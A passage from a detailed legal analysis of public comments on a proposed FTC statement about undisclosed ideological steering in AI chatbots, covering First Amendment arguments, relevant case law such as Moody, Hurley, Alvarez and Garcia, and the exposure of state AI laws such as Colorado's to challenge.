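The Cato Institute similarly objects to replacing many regulators with one. Its comment, by Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), is dated August 4, four days after the deadline. Cato argues that developers engage in expression when they decide how to train a model, which sources it should use and when it should withhold an answer. It asks the FTC to interpret Section 5 with restraint and suggests that the agency teach consumers to evaluate AI answers for themselves, as it already educates them about common frauds.

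### Calls for a rewrite

Sayyed is TechFreedom's senior competition counsel, although he commented in a personal capacity. TechFreedom promoted his comment and the one by Szóka and colleagues in the same press release, but the two comments differ on what the FTC may do. Sayyed thinks the agency could write a lawful statement about hidden steering.

His First Amendment concerns are narrower than those of the other objectors. He thinks the FTC would face First Amendment problems if it made companies describe their own design choices in the agency's terms, as putting "ideology" ahead of users. He also warns that the agency's one-sided examples could lead courts to infer that it is supervising viewpoints, and that companies cannot tell which hidden objectives count as ideological and which as protective.

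Sayyed lists eight revisions. Five follow from his criticisms, described above, of the preemption analysis, footnote 46, the selective exemptions, and the FTC's assumptions about what each company promised and what its customers expected and cared about. A sixth would limit the theory to matters that evidence can settle, such as whether a system consulted the sources its developer said it would. Under that limit, the FTC could not call advice false because of its viewpoint.

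The last two requests concern enforcement. The FTC would have to consider that many AI services are cheap, frequently used and easy to compare, which gives companies a reason to be honest. It would also have to promise that any future case based on unfairness would meet the separate legal test for unfairness.

Sayyed also proposes a safe harbour, which would protect a company from liability if it gave an accurate, factual account of its system's objectives in its own words. He says that before finalising anything, the FTC could use its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to collect information from companies and find out whether the secret steering it describes is happening.

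The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade association for small and medium-sized technology companies, also wants a revised final statement, but it makes no First Amendment argument. It agrees with the FTC that a developer may violate Section 5 by secretly making its AI's answers less accurate for ideological ends. It is concerned that small companies cannot tell what terms like "best output" require and cannot afford lawyers to find out.

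It asks for three safe harbours. The first would cover a developer that clearly discloses its safety, security or legal filters. The second would cover a system openly designed for a particular purpose, such as giving short answers or writing for children. The third would protect a company that builds an app on another developer's model and describes its own product accurately. This last request addresses a real gap in the proposal, which mostly refers to an "AI company", because a two-person firm using OpenAI's model has no practical way to know how OpenAI's raters scored answers about the minimum wage.

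### Opposition on other grounds

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) led a comment on behalf of 21 attorneys general, from 20 states and the District of Columbia. They do not mention the First Amendment. They argue that the FTC has misunderstood the technology, because no model is neutral to begin with and developers often improve accuracy by correcting bias in the training data. They also argue that the agency has no power to declare state laws preempted. They urge the FTC not to adopt the proposal, though they would accept a revised one that got the facts and the law right.

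The attorneys general have a practical reason to be wary of free-speech arguments. They enforce state laws against deception, and a court ruling that barred the FTC from regulating chatbots' answers would probably bar the states too. They would also go further than the FTC on hallucinations, which the agency excuses as a technical limitation. The Massachusetts Attorney General and the others warn that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, and that leaving them in would then be a design choice. The Washington Legal Foundation sees state enforcement as part of the danger, predicting that officials applying California's deception law might disagree with the FTC about which answers are true, leaving companies to satisfy both.

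Several civil rights and consumer organisations also opposed the proposal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw it, in a comment joined by eight other groups. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which commented on behalf of its low-income clients, wants the FTC to abandon the proposal. In its announcement, *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the Center objects that the FTC treats any attempt to remove bias from an AI system as a loss of accuracy, contrary to more than a decade of research.

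The Consumer Federation of America (2026) also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal completely. It first argues that the FTC is claiming powers Congress never gave it and tying itself to a political agenda. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) filed a comment that cites its earlier writing in defence of state AI laws.

A court could accept these arguments about bias and statutory authority without addressing free speech. For example, if a company showed that its adjustment made a hiring tool more accurate, the FTC would have no basis for claiming that the adjustment suppressed accuracy, and a judge could dismiss the case on that ground alone.

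### Where the objectors disagree

The table covers the commenters who raised First Amendment concerns.

| Commenter | What they treat as speech | View of required disclosure | Request to the FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF | Developers' choices, the outputs, and users' access to them | May be lawful for plain facts | Withdraw |
| ACLU | Expressive outputs, but not decisions on hiring, housing or credit | Doubtful for editorial choices, acceptable for hiring tools | Do not adopt |
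| Jindia and colleagues (Free Press) | AI-generated statements, but not discriminatory decisions | Opposed for editorial policies, but in favour of transparency and audits | Withdraw |
| Washington Legal Foundation | Outputs, and users' right to receive them | Opposed on contested topics | Withdraw |
| Szóka and colleagues (TechFreedom) | Answers, most of them non-commercial | Acceptable for paid recommendations, not for political bias | Keep to existing deception doctrine |
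| The Future of Free Speech | All generative AI outputs | Not addressed | Decline cases that interfere with expression |
| Purnell and Thierer (R Street) | Software design, including a model's ideology | Doubtful for ideology | Focus on state burdens on interstate commerce |
| Cato Institute | Developers' choices about training and answers | Prefers consumer education | Show restraint |
| Sayyed | Depends on the application | Acceptable if purely factual | Make eight revisions if it proceeds |

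The objectors disagree most sharply over Colorado. The ACLU says that a program that screens tenants or ranks job applicants is making a decision, and that a state can forbid discrimination in that decision just as it can in a person's. The Cato Institute considers Colorado's replacement law a restriction on speech because it would push developers to retrain their models, add caveats or withhold outputs.

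The ACLU's account fits the replacement law better because that law seems to exclude general chatbots, for which Cato's argument would be strongest. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF likewise describe such laws as rules about how people use a tool to allocate housing, jobs and credit, although they concede that some applications may raise constitutional questions.

This disagreement could still matter after the FTC's proposal is gone. If courts adopted Cato's broader view, companies could use it to challenge state anti-discrimination laws, which the ACLU and Free Press want to preserve. Sayyed avoids taking a side, calling the question "application-specific" and noting that *Moody* did not decide the status of AI training.

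None of the objectors defends requiring a company to label itself ideologically biased, but they differ on requirements to disclose factual information. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think a law might validly require developers to publish system prompts or the sources of their training data. The ACLU is comfortable with a New York City law that requires transparency and audits for automated hiring tools, but it expects constitutional problems if the FTC polices how developers disclose their editorial decisions.

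Free Press's request is the hardest to reconcile with its objection. Jindia and colleagues say that forcing online platforms to make disclosures is like making a newspaper explain its editorial policies, "an obvious First Amendment breach." A few pages later, they ask the FTC to promote transparency and regular audits for all AI tools. These positions are consistent if the FTC only encourages transparency, or requires it only of tools that make decisions about people, but they don't state either limit.

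The objectors also disagree about whether better drafting would help. Sayyed wants the FTC to state its rule neutrally. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say a neutral accuracy standard would still be viewpoint discrimination, because it would forbid developers to build models that express a particular outlook. That objection is strongest against a rule about what models may output and weaker against Sayyed's version, under which a developer could build an openly socialist or conservative model and would be liable only for misdescribing it. The three groups accept that ordinary deception law may cover such misdescription.

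Sayyed's rewrite might have much the same practical effect as the withdrawal the others requested. With all eight revisions, the FTC would mostly be telling companies that the 1983 Deception Statement applies to AI. Sayyed says the existing framework is sufficient and offers his revisions only in case the agency goes ahead.

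## Whether what an AI model says is protected speech

Most objectors treat a chatbot's answers, or the design choices behind them, as speech. If courts agree, any penalty for an answer's slant would face strict scrutiny. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), warns that rejecting this view would give the government "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people.

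The Supreme Court has not decided whether an AI model's output is protected speech, but two of the FTC's footnotes give the objectors some support. In footnote 40, which the ACLU quotes, the agency says users would not expect output that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment." That wording implies that other output is protected. In footnote 44, on the constitutional limits of state AI laws, the agency also seems to assume that a model's outputs can be truthful speech. These remarks would be awkward for the FTC in court, but they would not bind a judge.

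The objectors do not need to show that a model has rights of its own. EFF, which filed a brief on the subject with the Center for Democracy and Technology, says that imagining a chatbot as a thinking, speaking robot leads people to overlook the human choices behind its words, which are made by the model's developers and users. The objectors also rely on a line of cases in which the Supreme Court extended old protections to new media.

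### The developer's editorial judgment

In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the veterans who ran Boston's St Patrick's Day parade refused to let a gay rights group march behind its own banner. Massachusetts courts ordered them to admit the group under a state anti-discrimination law. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The veterans had let in nearly everyone else, and the parade had no obvious theme, but the Court held that a speaker does not need a "narrow, succinctly articulable message" to have the right to choose what its parade includes.

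In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Court applied the same principle to social media. Florida and Texas had limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, so it did not finally decide whether either law was valid. But a majority explained that platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts under their own standards. It concluded that Texas probably could not apply its law to products such as Facebook's main feed.

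A trial court in New York had already reached a similar result for search engines. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), eight New Yorkers who wrote in favour of democracy in China sued the Chinese search company Baidu for keeping their work out of its American results. The judge dismissed the suit. He compared Baidu to a newspaper deciding what to print, and held that the company had a right to favour some political views over others.

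*Zhang* is probably the objectors' closest precedent, since it concerned a deliberate political slant in an automated service that people use to find information. But it was one trial judge's decision, and the plaintiffs sued under civil rights laws. They did not claim that Baidu had advertised its results as neutral.

The objectors say AI developers make editorial choices, as social media companies do. The ACLU compares OpenAI's published instructions for ChatGPT to a social media company's policy on hate speech. The Future of Free Speech says developers also exercise editorial discretion when they select training materials. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller writes that "[w]hat the FTC calls 'steering' is what the Supreme Court calls editing."

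Parades, social media feeds and search results arrange what other people have said, while a chatbot produces new sentences that nobody wrote and that its developer has usually never seen. This difference could help either side. A company whose product supplies the words looks more like an author than one that passes along a stranger's post. But every marcher in *Hurley* and every post in *Moody* had a human speaker behind it, so the Court did not have to decide whether there was any speech to arrange.

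In a footnote, the *Moody* majority also said it was not dealing with feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the company's own. By that reasoning, a developer that gives its raters a written policy has a better claim to editorial judgment than one that trains its model on whatever gets the most approving clicks. Lower courts may protect less. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises an August decision by a federal court in San Jose that treated a platform's blocking of speech as protected, but not its recommending of speech.

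### Justice Barrett's question

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but wrote separately about automation. She thought the First Amendment would protect people's decision to remove posts supporting a certain candidate, even if an algorithm they built to find those posts did most of the deleting. She then imagined a platform's owners simply telling an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and letting a language model decide what counts as hateful. In that case, she asked, "has a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice?"

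She did not answer, but she worried that technology can weaken the connection between what a system does and a person's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. Sayyed cites the passage as evidence that members of the Court consider the status of AI an open question.

Barrett's examples suggest that protection might vary with how specific the human choice was. Suppose a user asks whether a higher minimum wage cost jobs, and the answer is slanted. If the developer wrote a system prompt telling the model to stress job losses, the slant comes directly from a person's decision, as in her first example. If the developer told the model only to be fair and left it to determine what fairness required, the case is closer to her second. If the slant came from an unnoticed accident in the training data, it is hard to find any expressive choice.

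The FTC's theory depends on deliberate steering, so its best evidence would be something like written guidelines that told raters which answers to prefer. But those guidelines would also support the argument that the outputs are protected speech, because they would show a judge that people at the company chose the view they wanted the chatbot to favour. Hallucinations and other accidents have the weakest claim to express anyone's view, and the FTC mostly excuses them.

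The FTC could argue that a company should not be able to sell a chatbot as having no agenda and then defend the chatbot's agenda as editorial judgment. This argument has some merit, but it supports a complaint about the advertisement better than a claim that the chatbot's answers are not speech, because the Court said in *Moody* that a compiler's rights do not depend on whether the audience would attribute the compiled views to it.

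Some scholars would deny that what an AI model says is protected speech. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a model's words are not the speech of the model, its developer or its user. He reasons that a model has no constitutional rights, and that its developer has built a system that can say nearly anything and so does not intend to communicate any particular thing it says. In his view, a user who asks a question is not expressing the answer, because she does not know it yet.

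Salib's argument works well for most of what a chatbot produces. When ChatGPT explains how to descale a kettle, it would be odd to say that OpenAI has expressed a view about kettles. His argument is weaker for the conduct the FTC is worried about. A developer that trains its model to play down job losses cannot predict each sentence, just as the veterans in *Hurley* did not control every sign and costume in their parade, but it does intend the message the sentences share.

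Developers who claim a model's answers as their own speech may expose themselves to liability for those answers. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that US courts should hold the companies accountable for the harm their chatbots cause. A newspaper has full First Amendment protection and can still lose a libel suit. An AI company that describes its chatbot's answers as editorial expression will find it harder to argue to a jury in a defamation case that it did not make the statements at issue.

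### The user's right to receive and create

Users have First Amendment rights that do not depend on what the developer meant. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held foreign mail that it judged to be communist propaganda until the addressee sent back a card asking for it. The Court ruled that the law burdened the addressee's First Amendment rights. Justice William Brennan wrote in a concurrence that protecting speakers alone would leave "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers."

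*Lamont* helps the objectors because the decision did not depend on the senders' rights. A publisher in Beijing may have had no First Amendment rights, but the American who wanted its magazine could still object when his own government interfered with its delivery. The objectors can argue that a chatbot's user is in the same position, even if the answer has no human author.

They also cite *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Police searching a man's home for evidence of illegal gambling found obscene films, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Court reversed, recognising a right to receive information and ideas regardless of their social worth. Georgia could not punish someone for having obscene films at home, though it could still ban their sale.

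In both cases, though, people had made the pamphlets and the films, so neither decision settles whether someone can have a right to receive speech from a source that is not speaking. Users' interests also conflict. Someone who wants a progressive chatbot loses something if the FTC deters developers from building one, while someone who thought she was getting an impartial answer may feel that the FTC is protecting her right to good information. The Court's cases help the first user more, because they limit what the government can keep from readers and do not entitle readers to accurate information from private companies.

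Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that people who use chatbots to make things add their own expression when they write prompts, set standing instructions, upload sources and revise the output. On this view, a model is partly a tool, like a camera, and the government may not control what people create by regulating the tool.

Courts have already protected political material that people made with AI. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to ridicule her candidacy. California then restricted "materially deceptive" election content, and in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) a federal judge held that the restriction violated the First Amendment. The satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged a similar Hawaii law. The ACLU cites both *Kohls* and the resulting decision, *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), for the rule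 that AI-generated political speech is protected.

These rulings make it hard to argue that words or images lose protection because a model generated them. But they concern people who chose a message, used AI to produce it and published it under their own names. They don't establish that a developer has a right to put a hidden instruction in the system prompt. People who use AI to speak might even side with the FTC if such an instruction changed their message, for example by softening every joke a satirist wrote about one party.

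### The analogy to new media

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the violent video games case, California argued that games were different from books because the player takes part. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, answered that readers have long taken part in stories too, as in books that let them choose what happens next. Quoting a 1952 decision about film, he wrote that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears.

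The history of film is one reason for caution about denying First Amendment protection to a new medium. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that films were a business like any other, which left state censors free to ban them, and it did not reverse that position until 1952. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) describes the reaction to chatbots as one in a long line of panics over communications technology, and urges judges to recognise AI outputs as expressive to avoid looking foolish later.

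Chatbots look even more like speech than games do, because nearly everything they produce is language. Like games, they are interactive, and companies sell them just as they sell books. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that what matters is whether the government is regulating a chatbot's sale or its content, not whether the chatbot is called a product.

But the Court protected video games only after looking at how they communicate, and it found characters, dialogue, plot and music that people had created. A game's writers usually know every line a character can say. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, warned in *Brown* against assuming that a new technology is the same as a more familiar one. Fentonmiller calls language models "legally indistinguishable" from games and social media without examining how the models communicate, as the Court did for games.

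### *Garcia* and the cases since

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with the company's chatbot. She sued, and the company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds but lost, at least temporarily. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that the defendants compared the chatbot to computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media.

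Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and had listed media that chatbots resemble without showing why the resemblance mattered. She found Barrett's concurrence useful on that point.

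The ruling is narrow because Conway was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, a stage at which a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. She left open the possibility of reaching a different answer after hearing evidence. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case settled without a definitive answer, and thinks many chatbot outputs are protected. An analysis on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly argued that the First Amendment may cover some algorithmic outputs, though not necessarily all.

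*Garcia* was also a suit by a grieving parent who said a product had harmed her child, and she did not ask the court to penalise political content in the chatbot's output. A judge who doubted that a companion bot's messages to a teenager were speech might be much more suspicious of a federal agency that objected to a chatbot's account of racial inequality. The objectors therefore do not have to show that Judge Conway was wrong, although a clear ruling against her approach would help them.

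In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota law that bans "nudification" technology, software that makes realistic images of people's intimate parts from pictures that do not show them, arguing that the ban is a content-based restriction on speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the judge refused to block the law on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, and xAI appealed the same day.

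OpenAI faces a case more like *Garcia*. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told a federal court the company cannot use the First Amendment to avoid liability. A ruling for OpenAI could support the objectors, but a ruling for her might have little bearing on political opinions, because courts already treat speech that helps someone commit a crime differently from speech about public affairs.

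Megan Iorio, senior counsel at EPIC, told a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September that no extreme answer was right. She said some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, and that the greatest First Amendment danger in this area is probably the government's wish to control which viewpoints people see. That is a sensible reading of the cases so far. They strongly protect people who use AI to make political statements and give fairly good support to developers who deliberately shape political answers, but their support for protecting a model's other output is uncertain.

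### Answers and decisions

The ACLU distinguishes expressive outputs from automated decisions, which offers a way to limit the argument. The group classes decisions about jobs, housing and credit with steering a car or attacking a computer network, as conduct the government can regulate even when a model is involved.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether landlords in her city still discriminate against Black applicants. The developer has trained the chatbot to emphasise historical injustice, and it says yes. She can doubt the answer, check it or ask another chatbot. If the FTC punished the developer for that emphasis, it would be punishing an opinion on a public question. The same would be true of a state that punished a developer for the opposite emphasis.

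The tenant's landlord uses software built on the same model as the chatbot. The software has the model score forty rental applications out of 100 and automatically rejects everyone below 60. If the model gives lower scores to applicants from Black neighbourhoods, people lose homes without ever seeing an argument they could reject. In the ACLU's view, a state can penalise the landlord, and perhaps the software company, without taking any position on what the chatbot told the tenant.

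The ACLU relies on *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973). The newspaper had sorted its job advertisements into columns for men and for women, and it defended the layout as an editorial judgment. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the practice because the advertisements proposed illegal discrimination in hiring. The case helps the ACLU's argument because a newspaper has a much stronger claim to editorial freedom than a company that scores rental applications.

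A more recent example is *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a man said employers using Workday's screening tools had rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. A federal court in California allowed him to pursue a claim that the tools had a discriminatory effect.

The line is less clear than the ACLU suggests. The ACLU also cites the FTC's cases against RealPage and RentGrow, which sold tenant-screening reports containing inaccurate information. Those reports are statements about people, and the ACLU itself says courts have upheld the law behind these cases as a regulation of commercial speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech when it struck down Vermont's limits on using doctors' prescribing records for marketing. A company that sells scores could similarly argue that they are speech.

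States also cannot turn speech into conduct by relabelling it. Colorado defended its restrictions on talk therapy as regulation of medical treatment, but as Sayyed notes, the Court held in *Chiles* that a law's label does not determine whether it regulates speech. A state presumably could not turn a chatbot's political answers into conduct by calling them an "automated service" either.

The landlord's case holds up despite these problems because the state is objecting to the rejection. The Court allowed for this in *Sorrell* itself, explaining that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, even though the sign consists of words. The result is less certain if the landlord pastes two applications into an ordinary chatbot, asks which looks better and then decides for himself. The state could still hold him responsible for his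 choice, but the developer could plausibly argue that its model's output was only an opinion.

Retraining a model to score applicants more evenly may also change its answers about discrimination, which is part of the Cato Institute's concern about state laws. Courts would probably treat that change as a side effect of regulating conduct. Since *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court let the government punish a war protester for burning his draft card, courts have upheld laws that regulate conduct and incidentally affect speech under a more forgiving test than strict scrutiny. The developer could also avoid the side effect by correcting the scores in the screening software and leaving the general model alone.

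### Which state laws would fall with the proposal

If courts accepted the objectors' view, they would still have to ask what each state AI law regulates and, if it regulates protected speech, whether the state has a good enough reason. The laws on automated decisions would be the safest. California's new rules, which take effect on January 1, 2027, are an example. According to IAPP, they apply when a business uses a system to "substantially replace" human judgment in areas such as lending, housing and hiring. A business can comply without changing what any chatbot says about politics.

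Laws about the content of outputs are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. The California and Hawaii restrictions on election material have already failed in court. Minnesota has a stronger interest in protecting people from fake sexual images of themselves, and its ban on such images might pass even a demanding test. But xAI is challenging the ban as too broad, so the state may have to show that the ban does not also prohibit harmless images.

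Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act would raise several different questions. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the act requires operators to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and "simulated emotional dependence," and have a protocol for responding to talk of suicide. It also forbids them to present a chatbot's outputs as equivalent to licensed professional services. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

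The rule about professional services resembles the basis of the FTC's case against DoNotPay and should be safe as ordinary advertising law. The protection against sexual content has some support from *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court let Texas require pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The rule on emotional dependence is more vulnerable to challenge. It limits what a chatbot may say to a teenager because of the effect the words may have, and in *Brown* the Court refused to let California restrict violent games on similar grounds without better evidence of harm. The suicide protocol perhaps serves the state's strongest interest, since it could save lives without favouring anyone's opinions.

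The argument that AI output is protected speech endangers some state laws that the ACLU and Free Press might want to keep, particularly those governing what companion chatbots say. But a state that wants to prevent suicides can point to a specific harm and a measure aimed at it. The FTC would have to defend penalties for undisclosed "ideological" answers, where both the harm and the category are much less clear.

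xAI makes the broadest claim in its lawsuit against Colorado. It argues that each choice it makes in building Grok, from training data to system prompts and guardrails, is an editorial judgment that reflects its philosophy, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. The suit challenged Colorado's original AI law, which required care to prevent algorithmic discrimination but made an exception for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination," a phrase that Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* quotes from the complaint. xAI says the exception shows that the state was favouring one side.

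If xAI won on that theory, the FTC's proposal would be vulnerable too, because the choices xAI calls editorial are the ones the FTC wants to call steering. The FTC also cites xAI's "truth-seeking" slogan among the promises it might enforce. The Justice Department has avoided this problem so far. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) explains that the department intervened on xAI's side by arguing that Colorado's law violates the Equal Protection Clause. A court could accept that argument without deciding whether Grok's answers are speech.

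The court has not ruled on either theory. The April order suspending enforcement was "not on the merits," according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). It came because the legislature was likely to replace the law, which it has since done. The National Law Review (2026) says the replacement makes many of xAI's claims moot because it drops the duties at the centre of the lawsuit. xAI could still challenge the new law, but it might struggle to show that a law about decisions in areas such as hiring and lending restricts a general-purpose chatbot.

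The timing depends on Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who must write rules for the new law before it takes effect. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes the order, which gives xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction once the state adopts final rules. The suspension lasts until 14 days after the judge decides that request. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) interprets the arrangement as also covering the replacement law.

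The rules were still in draft on October 26, when Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that Weiser's office had kept the January 1 start date and offered businesses only a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." If Weiser adopts the rules by the end of December, xAI's deadline to file its motion will be late January at the latest. The court could then rule on whether a chatbot's design is protected expression, unless it decides that the new law does not apply to Grok.

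## Whether the FTC can enforce a promise of accuracy without judging the answers

If a tyre company advertises that its tyres last 60,000 miles, the FTC can have an engineer measure the tread. The agency says it would do the same kind of work with chatbots, checking a company's claim about its product. Szóka and colleagues answer that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity." To check whether a chatbot is accurate, an official has to read its answers and decide which are right.

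Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, accepts the FTC's distinction, though he criticizes the proposal as a whole. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, thinks the agency's rhetoric suggests that it wants to sue over progressive answers. But he reads its legal analysis as covering only statements about AI models, not statements by them. On that reading, a company could make its chatbot as left-wing as it liked, as long as it did not claim or imply otherwise.

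### Lies, fraud and advertisements

The First Amendment protects some false statements. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) concerned a member of a California water board who lied at a public meeting about being a retired marine and holding the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. The Supreme Court struck down the act. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, said that falsity alone does not put a statement outside the First Amendment. He reasoned that if Congress could ban this lie, it could draw up a list of subjects on which nobody may say anything false. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote his warning that such a power would be "unprecedented in this Court's cases or in our constitutional tradition."

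Two more justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds, and three dissented. But both groups warned against penalising false statements about history, the social sciences and similar subjects, because officials who try to punish errors there may also suppress the truth. Most of the questions that concern the FTC are about such subjects.

Kennedy distinguished lies told to obtain money or something else of value. The Court had dealt with an alleged lie of this kind in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003). Professional fundraisers allegedly told donors that a significant share of each gift would go to a charity for Vietnam veterans, while keeping 85 cents of every dollar. Asking for charitable donations is fully protected speech, yet the Court unanimously let Illinois sue for fraud. The state had to prove that the fundraisers knowingly misrepresented where the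 money went, but it did not have to judge whether the charity did good work.

An AI company could tell the same kind of lie to sell subscriptions. If it says that no advertiser influences its chatbot's recommendations, but advertisers have paid it for that influence, a court can use the company's financial records to determine that the claim was false.

Szóka and colleagues would confine the FTC to commercial speech, and they point to limits the agency has accepted before. In its 2023 guides on endorsements, it acknowledged that it could not pursue people who buy fake followers out of vanity. It also left political speech out of its 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. In 2020, when Republican lawmakers wanted the FTC to act against alleged censorship on social media, its Republican chairman, Joe Simons, said the agency's authority "focuses on commercial speech,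 not political content curation."

None of these limits prevents the FTC from regulating advertisements for chatbots, and Szóka and colleagues partly concede this when they describe a news channel's slogan as "potentially" commercial. Their argument about proof is stronger, and that slogan illustrates it best.

### "Fair and Balanced"

In July 2004 the liberal group MoveOn.org petitioned the FTC to act against Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced." MoveOn said the slogan was false advertising because the channel had a Republican bias. According to Eggerton's *FTC Won't Investigate Fox Slogan*, FTC chairman Timothy Muris replied that he knew of no case in which the agency had investigated a news organisation's slogan. He said he could not evaluate the petition without evaluating the news itself, "a task the First Amendment leaves to the American people, not a government agency."

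Chellie Pingree, president of Common Cause, which supported MoveOn's petition, had anticipated this answer. She agreed that the First Amendment protected Fox's programmes but said it did not protect deceptive marketing of them. Farsetta quotes her in *Vulpes* as saying that Fox had no duty to be fair and balanced, "just not to market itself as fair and balanced." The FTC now makes essentially the same argument about chatbots.

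The agency could argue that its evidence would be better than MoveOn's, because it wants to compare a company's advertising with the company's own instructions, while a critic of Fox had to judge its slant by watching the news. But *Outfoxed*, the documentary MoveOn was promoting at the time, featured internal memos in which a Fox executive told staff how to approach the day's stories, and Muris still refused. A memo telling reporters to emphasise one side of a story doesn't prove that the coverage was unfair, because the executive may have thought other channels were neglecting that side, and somebody still has to decide what fair coverage would have looked like.

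Muris's refusal has limited legal weight. He issued a short statement on the day of the petition, no court reviewed it, and a later chairman may disagree with him. But the refusal shows that the FTC once considered the distinction it now relies on and thought it would not work for political news.

Fox dropped the slogan in 2017 and adopted "Most watched. Most trusted." Szóka and colleagues treat the first half as verifiable and the second as purely subjective. But the second half may be partly verifiable too, since a pollster can ask viewers which channel they trust. The FTC could test that claim without deciding whether viewers were right to trust Fox.

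Publishers of reference books have made grander promises than any AI company. Szóka and colleagues found that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* offered readers the "sum of human knowledge" in 1910. The *Encyclopedia Americana* of 1922 promised accuracy, fairness and "scholarly impartiality," with no political or religious bias, and in 2003 Microsoft called the content of its *Encarta* encyclopedia trustworthy and accurate. The FTC did pursue encyclopedia publishers, but over how they sold the books. In the 1970s it acted against Britannica because the company's door-to-door salespeople had disguised the purpose of their visits, a practice the FTC could judge without assessing the encyclopedia's contents.

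The agency's restraint does not prove that it lacked the power to do more. Perhaps nobody brought it evidence that *Americana*'s editors had secretly agreed to favour one party. But to enforce the promise of impartiality, the commission would have had to review entries on slavery, labour unions and the Catholic Church, with no obvious limit on which others to review.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF imagine the proposal applied to newspapers. In their example, an agency announces that newspapers have promised to report the truth and that readers rely on that promise, so a paper that puts an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy must change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups think everyone would recognise this as an attack on the press.

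The FTC could reply that people understand newspapers and chatbots differently. Most readers know that a newspaper has owners and an editorial page, while a chatbot's user gives it a task and may think of it as more like a calculator. That is a reasonable point about what consumers expect, but an official deciding whether a chatbot's answer about immigration was accurate would still need the same knowledge and opinions as one grading a newspaper article.

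### Advertising a book of bad advice

The FTC has more often acted against publishers whose books promised better health. In *Rodale Press, Inc.* (1967), it ruled against the publisher of *The Health Finder*, which Rodale had advertised as an encyclopedia containing the answer to any health problem. The FTC said it was challenging the advertisements, not the book. It found that Rodale had told readers in the advertisements that they could prevent most diseases by following the book's advice.

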